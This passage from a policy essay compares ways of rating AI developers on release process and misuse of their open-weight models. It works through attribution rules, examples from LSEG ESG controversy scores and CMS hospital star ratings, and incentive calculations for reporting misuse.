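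Dividing the cases equally among developers accounts for every victim. But each developer's share shrinks as more developers release equivalent models. With ten such models, each developer would be assigned 30 cases, even if none had behaved any better. The rule also ignores what each developer did, so if Z filtered its training data and the others didn't, Z would still be assigned 100 cases.

Marginal misuse usually means the leave-one-out estimate, which correctly measures what X alone could have changed. But it produces perverse ratings, because developers can drive everyone's score towards zero by copying each other.

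A better rule would start with how many cases the developers could have prevented together. Suppose there would have been 180 cases instead of 300 if all three had filtered their data. The rater divides the 120 avoidable cases equally among the developers that skipped the filter. If all three skipped it, each gets 40. If only Z filtered, and its would-be misusers went to X and Y, X and Y get 60 each and Z gets none. Z's filter prevented nothing by itself, but this rule still gives Z a reason to use it, and gives X and Y a reason to follow.

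The estimate of 180 would be rough, since the evidence on filtering comes mostly from laboratories. The rater also has to decide which releases count as simultaneous, and can fairly include those whose developers each made their decision without knowing that the others were about to publish. A developer that knew an equivalent model was already public belongs in a later group, and the rater should compare its release with what people could already download. By that comparison, an unfiltered copy of an existing model will add very few cases, so a rater who objects to such a release will have to mark the developer down for its release process.

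## Combining process and misuse in a rating

A rater who has scored a developer's release process and estimated the misuse of its models still has to decide what to publish, and most readers want one grade. But the misuse estimate is usually much less certain than the process score, and it may depend more on who looked for misuse than on how much occurred. Combining the two carelessly can therefore produce a grade that is worse than either score alone.

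### Five designs

The simplest option is to publish only the process score. This rewards precautions, and a developer can't lose marks for being popular or unlucky. But a developer can game the score by doing the minimum for each item on the checklist. For instance, it could use a data filter that catches only the most obvious pictures, and its grade wouldn't change when the filter turned out not to work.

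A rater can instead publish a process score and a misuse score side by side. This rewards developers for improving either, and readers can use the one they need. But readers have to combine the scores themselves. Developers will advertise their better score, and journalists who want a ranking will probably average the two and leave out the rater's warnings.

A rater can combine process and misuse in a weighted average. The *AI Safety Index* already averages its grades for six domains, and misuse could be a seventh. However, an average lets a developer make up for misuse of its models with paperwork. If the weights are equal, ten more points for process cancel out a loss of ten points for misuse, so a developer will pursue whichever ten points are easier to gain.

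A cap prevents a developer from offsetting serious misuse with a good process. After serious misuse, the developer can't score above, say, 50. The cap gives developers a strong reason to avoid whatever triggers it, but no reason to reduce lesser misuse. Developers would game it mainly by arguing that an incident wasn't serious or that the model wasn't theirs.

A rater can also re-examine a developer's process score when recorded misuse of its models passes a threshold, without letting the misuse change the grade directly. The score falls if a filter didn't work as the developer reported, and stays the same if the developer did what it reasonably could. This rewards precautions that hold up under review. A developer might game the system by keeping recorded misuse just under the threshold or by tidying its files before the review. Reviewers who know that something went wrong will also tend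 to find fault, as the students did in Baron and Hershey's experiments. The rater could reduce this bias by re-examining a few randomly chosen developers at the same time, without telling the reviewers which ones had passed the threshold.

### Company scores that fall after bad press

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells investors scores for how companies handle environmental, social and governance matters. LSEG (2026) calculates a base score from 186 measures, using information companies publish about themselves. Some of these measures are results, such as emissions, but many are policies, so the base score is roughly comparable to a process score. LSEG also publishes a combined score that takes scandals into account.

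To calculate a company's controversy score, LSEG counts the controversies that the media reported about it on 23 topics, including child labour, privacy and tax fraud. Large companies attract more press coverage, so LSEG multiplies the count by 0.33 for large companies, 0.67 for medium-sized ones and 1 for small ones. It calls these "severity weights", although they depend on the company's market value and not on how severe the controversy was. LSEG then ranks the companies that had controversies against others in the same industry, which gives each a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A company with no recorded controversy gets 100.

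If $b$ is the base score and $c$ the controversy score, LSEG's rule amounts to

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{b + \min(b, c)}{2}$$

If a company's controversy score is lower than its base score, its final score is the average of the two. Otherwise, the company keeps its base score. LSEG illustrates this with 22 water companies, two of which had one controversy each.

| Company | Size | Weighted count | Controversy score | Base score | Combined score |
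|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMJ | Small | 1 | 25 | 63.9 | 44.5 |
| LMN | Medium | 0.67 | 75 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| The other 20 | Various | 0 | 100 | 14.5 to 77.6 | Same as base |

LMN lost no points because its controversy score was higher than its base score. If its base score had been 90, the same controversy would have cut it to 82.5. The rule can therefore lower a well-run company's score for a controversy that would leave a badly run company's score unchanged.

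Another odd effect of the ranking is that EMJ lost more than 12 points because LMN, a larger company, also had a controversy. If LMN had stayed out of the news, EMJ would have been the only company with a controversy, and its controversy score would have been 50 instead of 25. Its combined score would then have been 57.

The most serious problem for a rater of AI developers is the automatic controversy score of 100 for a developer with no recorded controversies. Suppose two developers have the same base score of 64 and the same amount of misuse. One runs its model as a service and finds abuse in its logs, which newspapers report. Its controversy score falls to 25, so its combined score is 44.5. The other publishes its model's weights, and nobody traces any of the abuse to that model, so its combined score stays at 64. The size weights can't fix this, because they multiply the number of recorded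 controversies, which is zero for the second developer.

LSEG's rule does have one advantage over a plain average, in that a clean record can't raise a company's score. A plain average of 64 and 100 would raise the second developer's score to 82.

### LSEG's newer correction

LSEG's *ESG Scores and ESG Scores Plus scoring methodology* (March 2026) describes a newer product that subtracts a penalty for controversies from the base score instead of averaging. Each controversy counts fully on the day it happens, half as much after one year and not at all after two. Each additional controversy adds less to the penalty than the one before.

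The newer method also gives more weight to kinds of controversy that the news rarely covers. Under LSEG's formula, a single report of child labour on the scoring date gives a company about 4.5 of the 5 possible penalty points in that category, while a single report of anti-competitive behaviour gives it about 1.2. This stops common complaints from outweighing rare ones by number alone, but the kinds that are rarely reported aren't necessarily more serious. An AI rater who copied the method might penalise an unusual kind of fraud more heavily than a common kind of sexual abuse.

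To correct for size, LSEG measured how controversy scores rise with market value across many companies, then divided each company's score by the score expected for its size. The correction lowers a company's score by about 39 percent relative to that of a company worth a tenth as much. It changes more gradually with size than three fixed weights, under which a slight rise in share price can cut a company's count by a third.

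But LSEG removes the whole relationship between size and controversy, and part of it may reflect actual harm rather than attention. A company with ten times as many factories probably has more accidents as well as more reporters watching. A popular AI model likewise attracts both press coverage and abusers. Market value would also be a poor guide to attention in AI, where a small company's model can become famous within weeks. The correction described earlier is harder to calculate, but it avoids this confusion by treating detection and use separately.

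LSEG also reduces the penalty for companies whose base score is already below the median, on the grounds that bad news about a low scorer adds little information. That may suit investors, but in a rating meant to influence developers, it would mean that careless developers lose fewer points when their models are misused.

### American hospital stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the American agency that runs public health insurance for older people, rates hospitals from one to five stars, and outcomes count for much more in its rating than in any current rating of AI developers. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) sorts 52 measures into five groups. Three are outcome groups (mortality, safety and readmission), each with 22 percent of the weight. The other two are process groups, with 22 percent for patient experience and 12 percent for timely and effective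 care. Outcomes therefore make up 66 percent of the score and process 34 percent.

The CMS hospital ratings are a precedent for giving results a lot of weight, but only where the data are good. A hospital knows how many patients it treated and which of them died, and CMS generally doesn't let hospitals choose which measures to collect. An open-weight developer doesn't know how many people use its model or what they do with it.

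Even with two-thirds of the weight on outcomes, a hospital with poor safety could get five stars by scoring well elsewhere. For 2026, CMS capped hospitals in the lowest-scoring quarter for safety at four stars. The cap affected 15 hospitals, about 0.5 percent of those rated. Safety already counted for 22 percent of the rating, so few hospitals with such poor safety scores would have earned five stars anyway.

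CMS planned a broader penalty from 2027, which would take one star from every hospital in the worst quarter for safety, except those with only one star. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports that, on 2024 data, the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the one-star deduction would have lowered 459. A cap mainly makes the top grade more trustworthy, while a deduction also changes the grades of mediocre performers.

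Both penalties apply only to hospitals that report at least three safety measures. By CMS's figures, 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals report fewer, so about a quarter can't lose a star this way, however unsafe they are. These tend to be smaller hospitals with too few cases to measure reliably, which is a good statistical reason to exempt them. But the effect resembles that of LSEG's automatic 100, because a hospital can be penalized only if someone has collected the evidence.

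A rater of AI developers should use a fixed threshold instead of the rule's "worst quarter." The worst quarter is a meaningful group among thousands of hospitals, but with nine developers, two would always be in it, even if all nine had reduced misuse to almost nothing.

### The five designs applied to A, B and C

The three invented developers from earlier can show how much the choice of design matters. A runs its model as a service, where investigators find half of the misuse, while B and C publish their weights, and investigators find one case in 20. Suppose their process scores are 80 for A, 40 for B and 60 for C. Their misuse scores, where 100 is best, are 20, 80 and 80 on the raw counts. After correction for detection and use, they are 80, 20 and 85. (A rater could base these scores on all misuse or only on the misuse that each release added, and the arithmetic would be the same.)

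Suppose that a misuse score below 30 counts as serious for both the cap and the trigger, and that the cap is 50. Suppose also that the trigger leads to a new review, in which the reviewers find nothing wrong with A's process but find that B's data filter missed most of the explicit images, so they lower B's process score to 25.

| Design | A, B, C on raw counts | A, B, C after correction |
|---|---|---|
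| Process only | 80, 40, 60 | 80, 40, 60 |
| Side by side (process/misuse) | 80/20, 40/80, 60/80 | 80/80, 40/20, 60/85 |
| Average with equal weights | 50, 60, 70 | 80, 30, 72.5 |
| Cap of 50 | 50, 40, 60 | 80, 40, 60 |
| Trigger | 80, 40, 60 | 80, 25, 60 |

The average is the most sensitive to bad data. A comes last on raw counts, behind a developer with half its process score, but first on corrected counts, even though none of the three developers has done anything differently. On raw counts, A loses first place when misuse gets more than 25 percent of the weight and falls to last when misuse gets more than 40 percent. On corrected counts, A stays first unless misuse gets more than 80 percent. A rater who can't correct the counts should therefore give them very little weight in an average.

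The cap does less harm with raw counts, since A still finishes ahead of B. With corrected counts, B has the worst record of misuse, but the cap doesn't change its score because its process score was already below 50. A deduction of 20 points would lower B to 20. With raw counts, it would also lower A to 60, so a deduction depends more on good data than the cap does.

With the trigger, the raw counts prompt a review of A that turns out to be a false alarm. The review takes some of the reviewers' time, but A keeps its 80. The raw counts don't prompt a review of B, because a trigger can't detect misuse that nobody recorded, so B's bad filter goes unnoticed until somebody corrects the figures.

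Applied to the same figures, LSEG's rule gives scores of 50, 40 and 60 on the raw counts and 80, 30 and 60 after correction. It avoids the plain average's worst error, which was raising B from 40 to 60 because few people had noticed the abuse.

For open-weight developers, the best choice at present is probably to publish the process and misuse scores side by side and use misuse to trigger a review of the developer's process. A rater who must publish one grade could start from the process score, lower it when a review finds a fault, and cap it only when strong evidence shows which model was used, that the misuse was foreseeable, and that the developer skipped a practical precaution. Averaging the two scores should wait until someone can estimate detection rates well.

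### How long an old release should count

An open-weight developer can't recall a model, so people may still be misusing a 2022 release in 2030. If every new case lowers the developer's current grade, the developer can't restore it by reforming and has less reason to try. If old releases soon stop counting, a developer can release a model recklessly and wait for its grade to recover.

LSEG's two-year fade starts from the date of each controversy. If a model can't be recalled, new cases would keep entering the rating at full weight indefinitely. Starting the fade at the model's release date would solve that problem, but two years would be too short because evidence emerges slowly. The Anderegg prosecution still hadn't reached a verdict in August 2026, four years after Stable Diffusion's first release.

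A reasonable compromise would be to count misuse of a release fully for two years after the release date and then reduce its weight steadily to zero over the next three. In August 2026, a new case of misuse involving the first Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, would count as a third of a case in the developer's current grade. The periods are debatable, but the rater should fix them in advance.

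The release itself needs a separate record that never expires, because someone deciding whether to host the model cares about what people do with it now, however much the company has changed. That record should also stay open to correction. LSEG stops revising its July scores once they are more than five fiscal years old, even if the underlying data change. The same rule would be a mistake for a model release, because its misuse may only come to light in a trial years later.

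Developers could try to reset an old model's date by renaming it, or avoid the date by moving the model to a subsidiary. The rater should therefore tie the date to the weights, whatever the model's name or owner. If a developer promotes an old model again or builds a new product on it without fixing a known fault, the rater should treat that as a new decision.

### Credit for what a developer does afterwards

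A developer that responds well to misuse should get credit in its process score. Its misuse score should stay the same until misuse falls, because a quick response doesn't undo the harm to people whose images are already circulating.

Open-weight developers can do useful things after a release, such as asking hosting sites to remove abusive derivatives, helping investigators identify their model's output, and changing how they train their next model. Withdrawing the original weights, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, deserves only a little credit because it makes them slightly harder to find but leaves existing copies in use.

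Credit should depend on results that someone has checked. A rater who gave xAI points on the day it announced its restrictions on Grok would have had to withdraw them after investigators tested the separate app.

The credit also needs a limit, or developers could release carelessly and earn all the points back later. If proper data filtering is worth 15 points at release, cleaning up after skipping it might be worth at most 10. B, whose process score fell from 40 to 25 after the review, could then rise to 35 by releasing a properly filtered version and getting the worst derivatives taken down. It would still score five points lower than if its original filter had worked.

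### When there is no evidence

Suppose a fourth developer, D, has a process score of 60 and no recorded misuse. How the empty record is treated can affect D's rating more than anything D did.

| Treatment of D's empty record | D's grade |
|---|---|
| Count it as perfect and average | 80 |
| Count it as perfect under LSEG's rule | 60 |
| Count it as the worst possible and average | 30 |
| Leave misuse out and give its weight to process | 60 |
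| Publish no combined grade | Process 60, misuse unknown |

In the first row, D ties with A for first place, although nobody knows how people use D's model. In the third row, D gets a lower rating because this information is missing, even though D may be unable to collect it.

LSEG treats missing information in opposite ways. If a company doesn't disclose whether it has a policy on water use, LSEG scores it as though it had none, but when newspapers report no scandal, the company is scored as though nothing had happened. The first rule makes sense because the company could easily have published its policy, but a company can't publish evidence of misuse it has no way of seeing.

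When a hospital has no score for a group of measures, CMS leaves that group out and raises the weights of the others in proportion. If the safety score is missing, for example, each 22 percent weight rises to about 28 percent. This effectively assumes that the hospital's safety matches the rest of its performance. CMS limits the resulting error by comparing hospitals with others that report enough measures in the same number of groups, and by not rating hospitals that have too few. Of the 4,569 hospitals in the 2026 data, 1,366 received no star rating.

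Raters of AI developers could follow the same principle. Missing evidence that the developer could have supplied, such as how much explicit material its filter left in, should lower its process score. When nobody could have supplied the evidence, the misuse score should be "unknown", and if investigators have looked for misuse, the rater should add an upper limit on how much there could be. A rater should treat zero recorded cases as some evidence of a good record only if someone has searched for cases, for example if three hotlines searched and found none.

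### A right of reply

Attribution is unreliable enough that a rater will sometimes blame the wrong company, so developers need a chance to object before publication. CMS planned to let hospitals preview their 2026 ratings from 19 February to 20 March, almost two months before the public could see them. LSEG lets companies check the data it holds about them, add to it and request corrections online for free throughout the year.

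A month's notice before publication would also suit AI developers. The rater should send each developer the evidence against it, correct any factual mistakes and publish the reply next to the score, but keep the final decision. Some developers will not answer, as happened with the *AI Safety Index*'s survey, but that shouldn't prevent a rating.

Some evidence can't be shared with the developer. Sending it abusive images would be illegal, and a hotline may have shared a model's name only in confidence. An independent examiner whom both sides accept could then inspect the evidence where it is held and answer the developer's questions about it. If that is impossible, the rater could use the evidence to start a review but shouldn't deduct points based on it.

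If only developers can challenge their scores, the ratings will gradually become too generous, because developers will point out errors that lower their scores but not those that raise them. Researchers and victims' organisations should have the same right to challenge a score.

A rater shouldn't reduce the penalty for developers who don't contest a misuse finding. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025) cuts some fines by 35 percent if a hospital accepts that it broke price-disclosure rules and waives a hearing. That saves a regulator time when the facts are clear, but when the evidence about which model made an image is disputed, a similar reduction would encourage an innocent developer to accept the blame.

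### The incentive not to look

Any rating that counts recorded misuse gives developers a reason to avoid recording it. Suppose A switches off its monitoring, and its recorded cases fall from 40 to four. B and C each scored 80 for misuse with ten cases, so A would now score more than 80 on raw counts. Its equally weighted average would rise from 50 to more than 80, while people misusing its model would be less likely to be discovered.

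Correcting for detection removes this reward if the rater knows that monitoring has stopped. If the rater doesn't know and still uses the old detection rate of one half, A's four recorded cases give an estimate of eight, down from 80, and A's corrected score rises too.

Credit for reporting could offset the incentive, and a simple calculation shows how much it would take. Suppose a developer has found misuse that will cost it $d$ points if it becomes public. It gets a credit of $r$ points if it reports the misuse itself. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability $q$ that someone else will expose it, and the rater will then deduct another $k$ points for the concealment. Reporting costs $d - r$ points and silence costs $q(d + k)$ on average, so reporting is the better choice when

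$$r > d - q(d + k)$$

If the deduction $d$ is 15 points, the concealment penalty $k$ is 20 and the chance of exposure is one in five, a credit of more than eight points is enough. If the chance of exposure is only one in 50, the credit has to exceed 14.3 points, nearly the whole deduction. A harsher concealment penalty can't replace the credit in that case, because it would have to be 735 points on a 100-point scale.

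Where outsiders rarely discover misuse, a rater that deducts many points for cases developers report can't expect them to keep reporting. It would be better for such cases to trigger a review without any automatic deduction. Developers could still lose points if the review found that they had skipped an obvious precaution, so they would have some incentive to conceal misuse, but those with a sound process would have little to fear. The rater could limit this treatment to cases reported before anyone else raised them, so that developers don't wait until a newspaper is about to publish.

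Credit for reporting misuse doesn't help with a developer that never looks for it and so has nothing to report. The rater therefore also needs to give process points for looking, whatever the developer finds. For a hosted model, these points could depend on how many of an auditor's test requests the monitoring catches. An open-weight developer can't watch its users, but it can regularly sample derivatives of its model on hosting sites, give victims a contact address, and arrange checks with companies that run the model as a service. These steps should earn comparable points, or the rating would punish open-weight developers for lacking usage logs even when they had done everything else.

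The credit should not grow with the number of reports. If a rater gave points for each report, Amazon's million unusable reports would have earned it more credit than any other company. A rater could instead ask the organisations that receive the reports whether they were usable, and base the credit on their answers.

### Publishing the uncertainty

LSEG marks a score in its newer product as "indicative" when a company hasn't finished publishing its data for the year. This label is easy to understand, but a range would also show readers how wrong the score could be. B's average of 30 is based on investigators finding one in 20 cases of misuse of downloaded models. If they find one in five, B's estimated misuse per use falls to the level at which C scored 85 for misuse, and B's average rises to 62.5. If they find only one in 50, B's misuse score could be close to zero and its average close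 to 20. A rater should print B's average as "20 to 62.5, most likely about 30".

The order of the developers can be more certain than their scores. With equal weights and a corrected misuse score of 80, A averages 80. C would need a perfect misuse score to match that, and B would average at most 70 even with one. A should therefore rank first whatever the detection rate for downloaded models, as long as the estimate for A's own service is sound. That estimate depends on A's monitoring, so checking the monitoring would be a better use of an auditor's time than narrowing the range for B.

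Small differences between grades deserve less attention than readers usually give them. Of the 2,853 hospitals that CMS rated in both 2025 and 2026, 47 percent gained or lost at least one star. Some hospitals' performance had changed, but CMS had also altered its measures, and a hospital can lose a star because similar hospitals improved. Ratings of AI developers would rest on far less data and would probably change even more, so a rater should explain whether each change came from the developer's conduct, new evidence or a new method.

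Readers should also be able to see when a penalty has changed a grade. CMS doesn't plan to show on its public website which hospitals its safety cap affected, so patients won't be able to tell a hospital that earned four stars from one that lost a fifth star because of poor safety. An AI rating that uses a cap should show the grade before and after the cap, the incident that triggered it, and how confident the rater is that the developer's model was involved.
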